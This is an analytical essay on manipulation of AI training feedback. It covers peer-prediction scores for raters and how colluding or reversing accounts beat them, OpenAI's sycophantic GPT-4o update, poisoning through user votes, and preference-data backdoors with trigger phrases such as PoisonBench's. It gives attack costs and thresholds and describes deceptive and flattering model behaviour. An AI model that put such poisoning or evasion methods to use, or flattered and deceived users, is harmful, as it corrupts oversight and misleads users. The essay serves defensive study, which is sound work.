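The simplest rule, rewarding raters for agreeing with one another, can favor raters who don't read what they label. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which workers label messages as toxic or not, and only 5% are toxic. If honest workers are each right 80% of the time, two of them give the same label to $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the messages. A worker who labels everything "not toxic" without reading it matches an honest worker 77% of the time, because that is how often honest workers choose that label.

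Correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting the agreement that two raters show on different questions:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{same answer, same question}) - P(\text{same answer, different questions}).$$

The worker who always answers "not toxic" matches an honest worker 77% of the time on both shared and unrelated messages, and so scores 0. Two honest workers agree on 68% of shared messages and about 65% of unrelated ones, and so score 0.03. Their score is low because nearly all the messages have the same correct label. An evaluator should therefore compare scores only between raters who worked on similar material.

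When there are more than two possible answers, the rule first estimates which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same question than on different questions. It then counts those pairs as agreement, which might include ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-point scale.

### Honest raters, copiers and reversers

The scores are easiest to follow when the correct answer is "yes" half the time. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones. Their score is 0.18. In general, raters who are right with probabilities $a_i$ and $a_j$ score

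$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

A rater who guesses has $a_i = 0.5$ and scores 0 with everyone. A rater who reverses every honest judgement is right 20% of the time and scores −0.18 with an honest peer. Two such raters score 0.18 with each other because the minus signs cancel.

A rater's overall score is the average over their peers. In a pool of seven honest raters and three reversers, each honest rater scores 0.06 and each reverser scores −0.10. With three honest raters and seven reversers, the scores swap, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a negative score would keep only the reversers. A better formula can't remove this sign ambiguity. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) cites a proof that no peer prediction rule can reward universal honesty more than universal reversal without further knowledge of how the honest answers are distributed.

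Some rules can't identify even a single rater who reverses every label. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) score raters by how well a statistical model can predict their labels from everyone else's. They simulated adversaries who flipped the correct label with some probability. The adversaries looked least trustworthy when they flipped half of their labels. One who flipped all of them looked as good as an honest rater, because the score measures how much information the labels carry and doesn't show whether the rater is hostile.

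### Conditioning on a language model's answers

Copying is a more serious problem for correlated agreement than guessing is. Suppose several raters submit the answers of a language model that is right only half the time. A copier scores 0 against an honest rater, but two copiers score 0.5 against each other, because they agree on every shared question and on only half of the unrelated ones. That is almost three times what two honest raters score.

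Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the developer ask a language model the same questions. Their rule then compares raters only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same answer:

1. For each question that a rater answered, it picks a random peer who answered the same question and adds a point if they agree.
2. It picks another question that the peer answered and to which the model gave the same answer as to the first. It subtracts a point if the rater's answer to the first question matches the peer's answer to the second.
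3. It averages the results within each group and weights each group by how common that model answer is.

A copier gives the same answer throughout a group, so on average the added and subtracted points cancel.

| Pair of raters | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A copier and an honest rater | 0 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.5 | 0 |
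| A reverser and an honest rater | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Two reversers | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Conditioning doesn't affect the reversers, so a hostile majority still passes. It also lowers honest raters' scores when the model is good, because they get credit only for what they know beyond the model's answers. Two honest raters score only 0.12 if the model is right 80% of the time, and 0.03 if it is right 95% of the time.

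The method's guarantees depend on how raters cheat. In what Zhang and colleagues call a naive strategy, a rater answers some questions honestly and guesses or copies on the rest. Against this strategy, honest work earns the most if, after conditioning, the answers of two honest raters are more closely related than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest rater.

Other cheaters might form their own judgement and then combine it with the model's answer, for example by answering "yes" whenever either of the two is "yes". To rule out gains from this, copied answers must have almost no connection with the truth or with one another after conditioning. Zhang and colleagues prove that this stricter condition matters by constructing a case in which two raters who combine their judgement with the model's answer outscore two honest raters, by about 14% in one setting.

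They consider these strategies impractical and closer to malice than laziness. This distinction suits a developer who wants to catch lazy workers. But a hostile rater may well read the answers carefully before deciding which labels to falsify, so the stricter condition is the relevant one for manipulation.

### Results on real labels

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two sets of human labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two language models' answers, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts. They also had five language models label the same items three times each. They measured how closely different sources' labels were related after conditioning, on a scale where the two honest raters in the table would score 0.36.

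The stricter condition failed even when the developer and the copier used the same model. Two sets of the model's answers stayed related after conditioning on a third set, because the model doesn't answer identically each time.

The weaker condition held with one exception if the developer used the same model as the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where two sets of its labels scored 0.256 and two people's labels scored 0.225. This is worrying for reward learning because it involves the strongest of the five models and the only dataset of preferences between model answers.

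The researchers then replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied a language model, up to 20% with ones who guessed, and up to 20% with ones who mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC on the preference data, which is the chance that a random original worker scores above a random cheater. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an older method that alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each worker's error rates.

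| Model copied | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

EM did at least as well as the conditioned rule for four of the five models, but the conditioned rule never did badly. With GPT-4 copiers, its AUC was above 0.77 in nine trials out of ten, while the AUCs that the other three methods exceeded equally often were between 0.40 and 0.43. An AUC below 0.5 means the method tends to rank cheaters above honest workers. On the toxicity labels, the conditioned rule was always the best method or within 0.02 of it.

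A developer usually doesn't need the model's answer to every question, since answers to half of them were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case. If the developer doesn't know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest score. This worked when the copiers chose at random between two known models.

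The experiment treated every original worker as honest, although some may have been cheating. All five language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to raters who copy today's models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method can detect naive cheating, but detecting arbitrary cheating "may require substantial ground truth verifications".

### A shared list of answers

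Conditioning works only if the developer can obtain something close to the answers the cheaters share. An attacker who controls several accounts could give them all a private list of answers that the developer cannot reproduce.

Suppose a share $c$ of the accounts in a large pool follow such a list and everyone else is honest and right 80% of the time. If the list is random, the colluders average $0.5c$ and the honest raters average $0.18(1-c)$. The colluders come out ahead once they control more than 26% of the accounts. A hostile group would more likely have one member judge each question honestly and then submit the opposite answer from every account. Its accounts score

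$$0.5c - 0.18(1-c),$$

while honest raters score $0.18(1-c) - 0.18c$. The hostile accounts then come out ahead at 35%. Reversers who judge separately would need half the pool. A reliable majority is therefore not enough for this kind of score if the minority coordinates. Perfect agreement between accounts would look suspicious, but the attacker could have each account change a few answers at random, at the cost of a somewhat lower score.

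### Rules designed for comparisons

Correlated agreement assumes that the questions are interchangeable, which isn't true of comparisons. If a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* uses this connection to set payments. If one rater compares A with B, the rule finds a second rater who compared C with B and a third who compared C with A. Let each report be 1 if the rater preferred the first answer named and −1 otherwise. The first rater then receives

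$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3.$$

Someone who prefers A to B has reason to think that A is strong and B is weak, so they should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. This makes honesty the best response to honest peers. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the platform assigns them to the roles of A, B and C at random. When their peers are honest, an honest rater receives 0.33 on average, one who guesses receives 0, and one who reports the opposite of their preferences receives −0.33. If every rater reports the opposite, each receives 0.33 on average, the same as when everyone is honest.

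Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. However, the researchers chose women of similar age and background to limit disagreement. They report that the rule also worked in more varied groups, but warn that it may fail when preferences are polarised.

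Many platforms ask raters to rank several answers instead of comparing two. For these rankings, Chen, Feng and colleagues' *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) gives raters a point for each pair they order the same way as a peer and subtracts one for each pair they order differently. Scores for four answers therefore range from −6 for opposite rankings to 6 for identical ones. When the peers are honest, an honest ranking gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. This matters on platforms where workers need a minimum score to be rehired, because if honesty only maximised their average score, a dishonest ranking might still improve their chance of reaching the minimum.

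The guarantee allows some raters to be more accurate than others, but it assumes they are all trying to perceive the same underlying order. It also covers only one rater changing their behaviour at a time. If everyone submitted the same fixed ranking, they would all score at least as well as honest raters. The 2026 paper proposes shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each rater, so that a group can't agree to put the first answer on top. After that, only honesty and complete reversal earn the highest score. Shuffling would not stop raters who agree to prefer whichever answer praises a sponsor, because they can still recognise it.

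### Language models that predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They worry that a judge weaker than the models it evaluates may accept a convincing false answer. Their method measures how much an answer helps to predict another model's answer, instead of judging the answer directly.

Each round has three roles. The source is the model that receives the score, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that predicts the target's answer. The expert first calculates the probability of the target's answer without the source's answer, then with it. The source receives

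$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target}).$$

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. Every participant serves as both source and target with every other participant. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how the two usually respond.

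According to the main theorem, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. In such an equilibrium, nobody expects to gain by changing only their own behaviour. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, but another can give the same score. For example, if all the participants swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would be just as informative about one another.

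Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. If the participants' and experts' priors come from one population and don't differ too much, honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough pool. The theorem requires at least

$$16\,r \log\big(r + k/\delta\big), \qquad r = v/\epsilon,$$

participants and as many experts. Here $v$ limits how much the beliefs can vary, $\epsilon$ is the largest gain from lying that the evaluator will tolerate, $k$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $v = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and four possible answers, the formula gives about 720 of each. The proof refers to a condition with $\epsilon^2$ in place of $\epsilon$, which would make the number larger still. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results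 don't follow from this theorem.

### A very small expert

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama answered questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert, a model with only 135 million parameters, scored the answers. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and used DPO to train the damaged model on 120,000 of these preference pairs.

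This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by an LLM judge, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. In effect, peer prediction replaced the human raters. However, three of the four participants were honest, so the experiment doesn't test a deceptive majority.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores separated honest from deceptive answers. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. The researchers suggest that a misleading source hurts a weak expert's prediction more because a weak expert has to rely on the source, while a capable one can predict the target's answer by itself. They found the same pattern with a model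 that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

The pattern has exceptions. In a test of 36 combinations of expert and participant, the highest success rate, 80.6%, came from pairing a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants. The correlation between peer prediction scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge, the correlation was 0.24. An evaluator who picked the wrong expert could therefore reward wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert on a small set of tasks with known answers, which again requires some trusted labels.

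Neither theorem covers collusion. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, by contrast, any single model would usually still have gained by switching to honesty, even when most of the other participants were deceptive. But when three of the four were deceptive, the scores no longer reliably showed which models were honest.

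### From correct answers to preferences

All of Qiu and colleagues' questions had correct answers, although the method didn't use those answers. The correlation across subjects between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did test their rule on preference comparisons, but their model also assumes that each question has one correct answer.

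Raters can have different preferences without any of them being wrong. Suppose 70% of raters like concise answers, 30% like detailed ones, and each follows their own taste 80% of the time. On questions where the two tastes conflict, correlated agreement gives the majority an average score of 0.07 and the minority −0.07. Honest raters and reversers in the same proportions would get the same scores. If the developer removes raters with negative scores, the reward model learns only the majority's taste. If the developer pays by score, the minority can earn more by pretending to like concise answers.

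The developer could compare raters only with peers who share their tastes, but would have to know who belongs to which group, and an attacker could join any of them. Another option is to reward predictability instead of agreement, as Subramanian and colleagues do, so that a rater with consistent minority tastes gets a good score. But a saboteur who gave the same labels would get the same score.

The equilibrium results also assume that participants want a high score. *Carrot and Stick* leaves out people who have other reasons to distort a ranking. For someone with a stake in the trained model, paying by score only makes lying cost money. Suppose a platform pays $1 per point of correlated agreement on each comparison. An honest rater expects to earn 18 cents and a rater who reverses their labels expects to lose 18 cents, so each false label costs 36 cents. The poisoning attack on safety comparisons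 succeeded with 0.3% of the labels, which in a dataset of 100,000 pairs would be 300 false labels at a total cost of $108. Higher payments would make lying more expensive, but they would also increase the penalty for unusual tastes.

A larger and more diverse pool helps against an attacker with a fixed number of accounts. Forty accounts sharing a list of reversed answers would outscore the honest raters in a pool of 100. In a pool of 400, their average score would be about −0.11, compared with 0.14 for honest raters. This defense doesn't help if the attacker can keep adding accounts, or if a platform changes the labels after raters submit them.

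The developer could also score everyone against a few trusted raters. A reverser would then get a negative score even if most raters were hostile. Over 20 shared comparisons, an honest rater would agree with a trusted one about 14 times and a reverser about 6 times. An attacker who lies on only one subject is much harder to find. If that subject makes up 5% of the comparisons, the attacker's overall score falls only from 0.18 to 0.16. Labellers in Zhang and colleagues' preference data made roughly 180 comparisons each on average, and over that many, chance moves the score by about 0.03, more than the attacker's lies do. A separate score for the subject would drop to −0.18, but it would rest on only nine comparisons. Combining ten accounts from the same recruiter would give 90 comparisons, which is enough to see the difference if the developer already suspects both the subject and the recruiter.

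## User feedback and paid raters in production

Companies that run chatbots collect judgements from large numbers of users, who vote on the answers they receive, and paid raters, who write or compare answers. Outsiders know little about how well either source works. Most of the public evidence comes from user complaints, employees' accounts and documents that reporters obtained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

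On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

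Nobody had attacked the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains the model on several weighted reward signals at once, and that the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The votes probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

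A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight of user approval would each pass when tested separately, but would reverse the ranking when combined. OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

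### Why the tests agreed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), employees called this version HH, and four of them said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

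The A/B test was not independent of the training, because votes were both the new reward signal and one of the things OpenAI says such tests measure, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed the bias.

Users in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. A person told that their business idea is brilliant may simply be pleased. After the release, people could compare examples in public, such as a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, and the pattern of flattery became obvious.

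OpenAI did get a warning from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. OpenAI wrote that some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. According to both accounts, OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good metrics and launched because users seemed to like the model.

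Acting on the testers' doubts would have delayed the update, but only modestly: OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and further testing would have added a week or two. One correct warning doesn't show how reliable such testers are, and OpenAI has not reported how often they object to versions that turn out to be fine.

A direct test for sycophancy would have been stronger evidence, but OpenAI's launch process did not include one. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have had one. The behaviour was already known, since OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

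Such a test could require little work. An evaluator could give the old and new versions the same 200 prompts in which a user presents a weak plan, then count how often each version praises the plan. A rise from 10% to 20% would be a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. At two minutes per answer, one person could read all 400 answers in less than two working days.

The test should also have a fixed standard, because comparing a new version with the previous one can hide a fault that both share. The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

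OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. Because the sycophancy tests check for a fault OpenAI already knows about, they would not have caught the mentions of goblins that later spread through ChatGPT's answers. Expert testers and early users still have to find habits that nobody has thought to measure.

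### What users know and judges miss

Approval can be misleading in other chatbots as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, meaning a risk that the assistant would distort the user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. This held in every domain.

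The votes were more informative when harm appeared to have already happened. Conversations with actual distortion of the user's value judgements or actions had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average, but those with actual distortion of the user's view of reality still had a higher share. One possible reason is that people can regret acting on the chatbot's advice, while people who have adopted a false belief don't know that anything is wrong. If so, an evaluator who relied on votes would miss the more successful deceptions.

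The design of the voting buttons also affects what developers learn. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 people about ChatGPT's feedback features. The researchers conclude that the features encouraged simple, frequent comments on performance from individuals and discouraged discussion among users. More than three quarters of respondents were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. Recruitment was partly through technical forums, so the people who vote may be more varied than this sample, but developers can't assume that those voters represent all users.

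Complaints about specific errors are more useful. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI trained reward models on reports of false ChatGPT answers and other labelled comparisons, and that these models made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

Newer evidence suggests that users can also notice errors that an LLM judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to an answer. A model revised each answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

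The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the corrected revision in 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as mistakes, so the judge may not have preferred the uncorrected revision in all the remaining cases.

These percentages are uncertain because another language model decided whether a revision had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers also ran the experiment on answers with errors they had inserted, where kappa was 0.81. In that experiment, the judge chose the corrected revision in 54.6% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9%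 of those from Qwen3-8B. The 54.6% figure is safer to rely on, and it still means a strong judge failed to pick the corrected answer almost half the time.

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in an inserted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour changes in style over corrections of substance. It also did worse on problems that the revising model couldn't fix without help. An evaluator who uses similar models to write and judge answers therefore loses information about these problems, where it is most needed.

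The study used only objections, not praise. It also filtered out about half of the objections because they expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, that shouldn't change the answer for everyone. Most of the remaining objections contained far more information than a vote. In a smaller test with inserted errors, telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong, roughly what a thumbs-down does, raised its success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%. Describing the solution raised it to 80.8%. Written complaints are therefore a good way for evaluators to find failures that other tests miss, but a high share of thumbs-ups is poor evidence that there are none.

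### Votes meant to change the model

Someone could also use the voting buttons to manipulate a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces the desired content, then gives those answers a thumbs-up. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model's behavior can change for all users.

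The researchers tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters. They wrote the attacker's conversations themselves and used a public preference dataset to represent ordinary users. In one test, they tried to train the model to treat an invented animal as real. When attack examples made up 10% of the training data, the model chose the false claim in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack.

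The effect on ordinary conversation was much weaker. At this and somewhat larger volumes, the model went back to its earlier answers when the researchers asked open questions about invented animals or false financial news. In a preliminary test with a larger dataset, half of it from the attacker, the model gave the false content in 16% of answers. The attack worked better on code, where the model used an insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact.

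They also conclude that the paper's attack does not depend on the training method, but the evidence for this is thin. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5% of open answers.

Adding more honest feedback was a weak defence. For false financial news, the model still chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice questions when ordinary examples outnumbered the attacker's by 100 to 1, up from 34% before any attack. This indicates that a developer can't rely on a large user base to outweigh a consistent minority.

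Hillel and colleagues did not train or attack a commercial system through its voting buttons, and they report no case of anyone changing a deployed model this way. They contacted major providers about the weakness. The GPT-4o case confirms that user votes have influenced the training of a deployed model. However, a company may filter votes or combine them with other rewards. Either could weaken the attack, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

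General benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal such an attack. In the test with the invented animal, the model's score on a short version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed around 60%. The vote logs would be more useful, because an attacker has to vote in conversations related to the target. A developer could take questions from the conversations that received votes, ask the model those questions before and after training, and read the answers that changed. This takes some staff time for every update, and reading users' conversations reduces their privacy.

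Limiting how many votes from each account enter the training data would be cheaper. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 votes would have to control 40 accounts. Peer prediction could not easily find those accounts because it compares votes on the same answers, and chatbot users mostly vote on answers that nobody else sees.

### Spam from paid contractors

Paid raters should be easier to check than anonymous users because developers can choose them. Reporting on Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, shows how those checks can fail. In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine published an investigation based on the company's internal documents. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises the investigation's findings about "Bulba Experts", a programme that trained Google's AI systems.

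The programme was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to the documents, contractors flooded it with spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT or similar models. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers were still paid and that some returned after the company removed them. A former manager said nobody checked whether contractors had the degrees clients required. The same manager recalled that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to one team, where they spammed every task.

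A Scale AI spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The public reporting doesn't show how much of the spam reached Google or affected its models.

The spammers wanted to be paid for little work, and nothing in these reports suggests that they wanted to change how a model behaves. Random guesses in a minority of labels leave the ranking intact, but shared errors copied from a language model may change it. A team made up mostly of spammers can ruin all the data on its subject.

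There were ways to detect this spam at the time. Managers saw it in the work they reviewed, and supervisors were advised to use a tool that detects AI-generated text. The former manager said there were too few people to deal with it all.

Hidden test questions would catch raters who guess, even on comparisons, where AI-text detectors are no use. Suppose a platform mixes 20 comparisons with obvious answers into a contractor's work and requires 15 correct choices. Someone who guesses would pass about 2% of the time, while a careful rater who gets 90% right would pass about 99% of the time. For a contractor who labels 180 other pairs, this adds 11% to the number of comparisons, and someone also has to write the questions. But a rater who wants to steer the model toward one company's products would answer all 20 correctly, unless some of them concerned those products.

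### Annotation accounts for sale

A test of a contractor's skill doesn't show who is using the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Scale AI's platform Outlier and on competing platforms. Reporters used false names to contact traders through Facebook and WhatsApp. One trader said he prepared ten false accounts a day, and his group had about 1,000 members.

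The main motive was again money. Outlier pays more in Europe and North America than in poorer countries, so workers in poorer countries buy accounts registered in the higher-paying regions, or use someone else's and split the earnings with the owner. One worker in the account trade said a Canadian owner gave him half. Prices are hard to establish because some sellers are frauds. A reporter paid $100 for an account advertised at $70, and the seller then asked for another $50 without handing over the account.

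AlgorithmWatch raises the possibility of links to criminal networks but reports no attempt to steer a model. Some of these workers may label carefully. One said that poor work leads to suspension, so anyone who depends on an account has a reason to do well, and quality checks therefore find different people than identity checks do.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must verify their identity and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. The traders' experience supports the claim about deactivation. One coordinator complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and a worker in Germany said that bans had become much more common. Stricter checks take staff time and will sometimes exclude honest workers, but they would make it more expensive for a hostile group to acquire accounts.

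The danger from a few bought accounts would depend mainly on how the platform assigns work. If it distributes pairs at random, an attacker with 1% of the accounts labels about 1% of the pairs on any subject, and honest raters can outvote the attacker. Outlier also doesn't reveal its clients, which makes it harder to target a particular model, but that secrecy isn't dependable. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports a leak of client documents, after which Scale AI stopped its users from sharing documents publicly.

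Assigning work by expertise helps the attacker. If only ten accounts are qualified to judge a specialist subject, buying six of them gives the attacker a majority. The coordinator with the blocked accounts told AlgorithmWatch that his team could handle maths, physics and chemistry. A developer could also send a tenth of its specialist pairs to raters from a second company and look for subjects on which the two groups disagree. This would raise the cost of specialist labels by roughly a tenth, but it would fail if the attacker had bought accounts at both companies.

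## What a test of manipulation resistance in deployment would need

Hidden test questions, identity checks and second labelling companies each stop some attackers and miss others. A developer could find out which attackers each defence misses by attacking its own system. A small team could add false labels to a copy of the training data, knowing which labels are false and what change they are meant to cause. The team could then measure how much the false labels changed the trained policy, and check whether the people and tools protecting the data detected them, without knowing the true reward.

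A test should report both how much an attack changes the policy and whether the developer detects it, because an undetected attack may have little effect and a detected one may have had a large effect if the developer had missed it.

### A stated attacker

A claim that a system resists manipulation means little until it specifies the attacker's access, budget, knowledge and goal. Wu and colleagues, for example, vary whether their label-flipping attacker knows the reward model's architecture and whether it sees all or only part of the dataset.

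For a chatbot, the attacker might be a group that wants the chatbot to recommend one car manufacturer. The group has ten rater accounts and can submit 500 false labels in a dataset of 100,000, all on questions about which car to buy. It knows the training method but can't see other raters' labels. The developer should also decide in advance what counts as failure, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of car-buying answers that recommend that manufacturer.

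A developer should try several attack methods and report the most damaging result. Wu and colleagues tested methods that calculate how flipping each preference label would affect the trained model, and simpler ones that flip the labels of the pairs most similar to the target. The best method varied between domains, and the simpler ones often did as well or better. Defences designed for other kinds of data poisoning had limited effect, and on safety comparisons the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

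### How much planted data moves a policy

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how the same planted attacks affect different models. They used DPO to train 21 open models on partly corrupted preference data and compared each with a copy trained on clean data.

One attack altered 3% of HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the researchers added "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. The other attack added the trigger to 5% of UltraFeedback and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that the trigger would make a model, for example, less helpful or less truthful. The researchers prioritized pairs of similar overall quality, where a swap is harder to notice.

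Tolerance to attack varies between models as well as between tasks. Averaged over the four topics, the first attack raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned the topic by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. The increase also varied by topic within a single model. In Llama-3-8b, it was 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump.

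Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with this share. For Tesla in a small model called Phi-2, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied mentions by about 2.6. At that rate, going from no poisoned data to 0.1% would raise mentions by only about a tenth, so this particular curve doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour.

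The choice of trigger mattered more. The attack increased Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla by 6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 94 points when it was "energy saving mode". An evaluator who tried only the first phrase would have concluded that the model resisted the attack.

Changing the training method helped less. On Llama-2-7b, the second attack caused average damage of 30.0 with DPO, 22.7 with IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, and 28.6 with rDPO, which is designed for noisy labels. The paper describes rDPO as more vulnerable. These averages don't show that, but they do show that rDPO offered little protection.

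### Keeping the answer from the defenders

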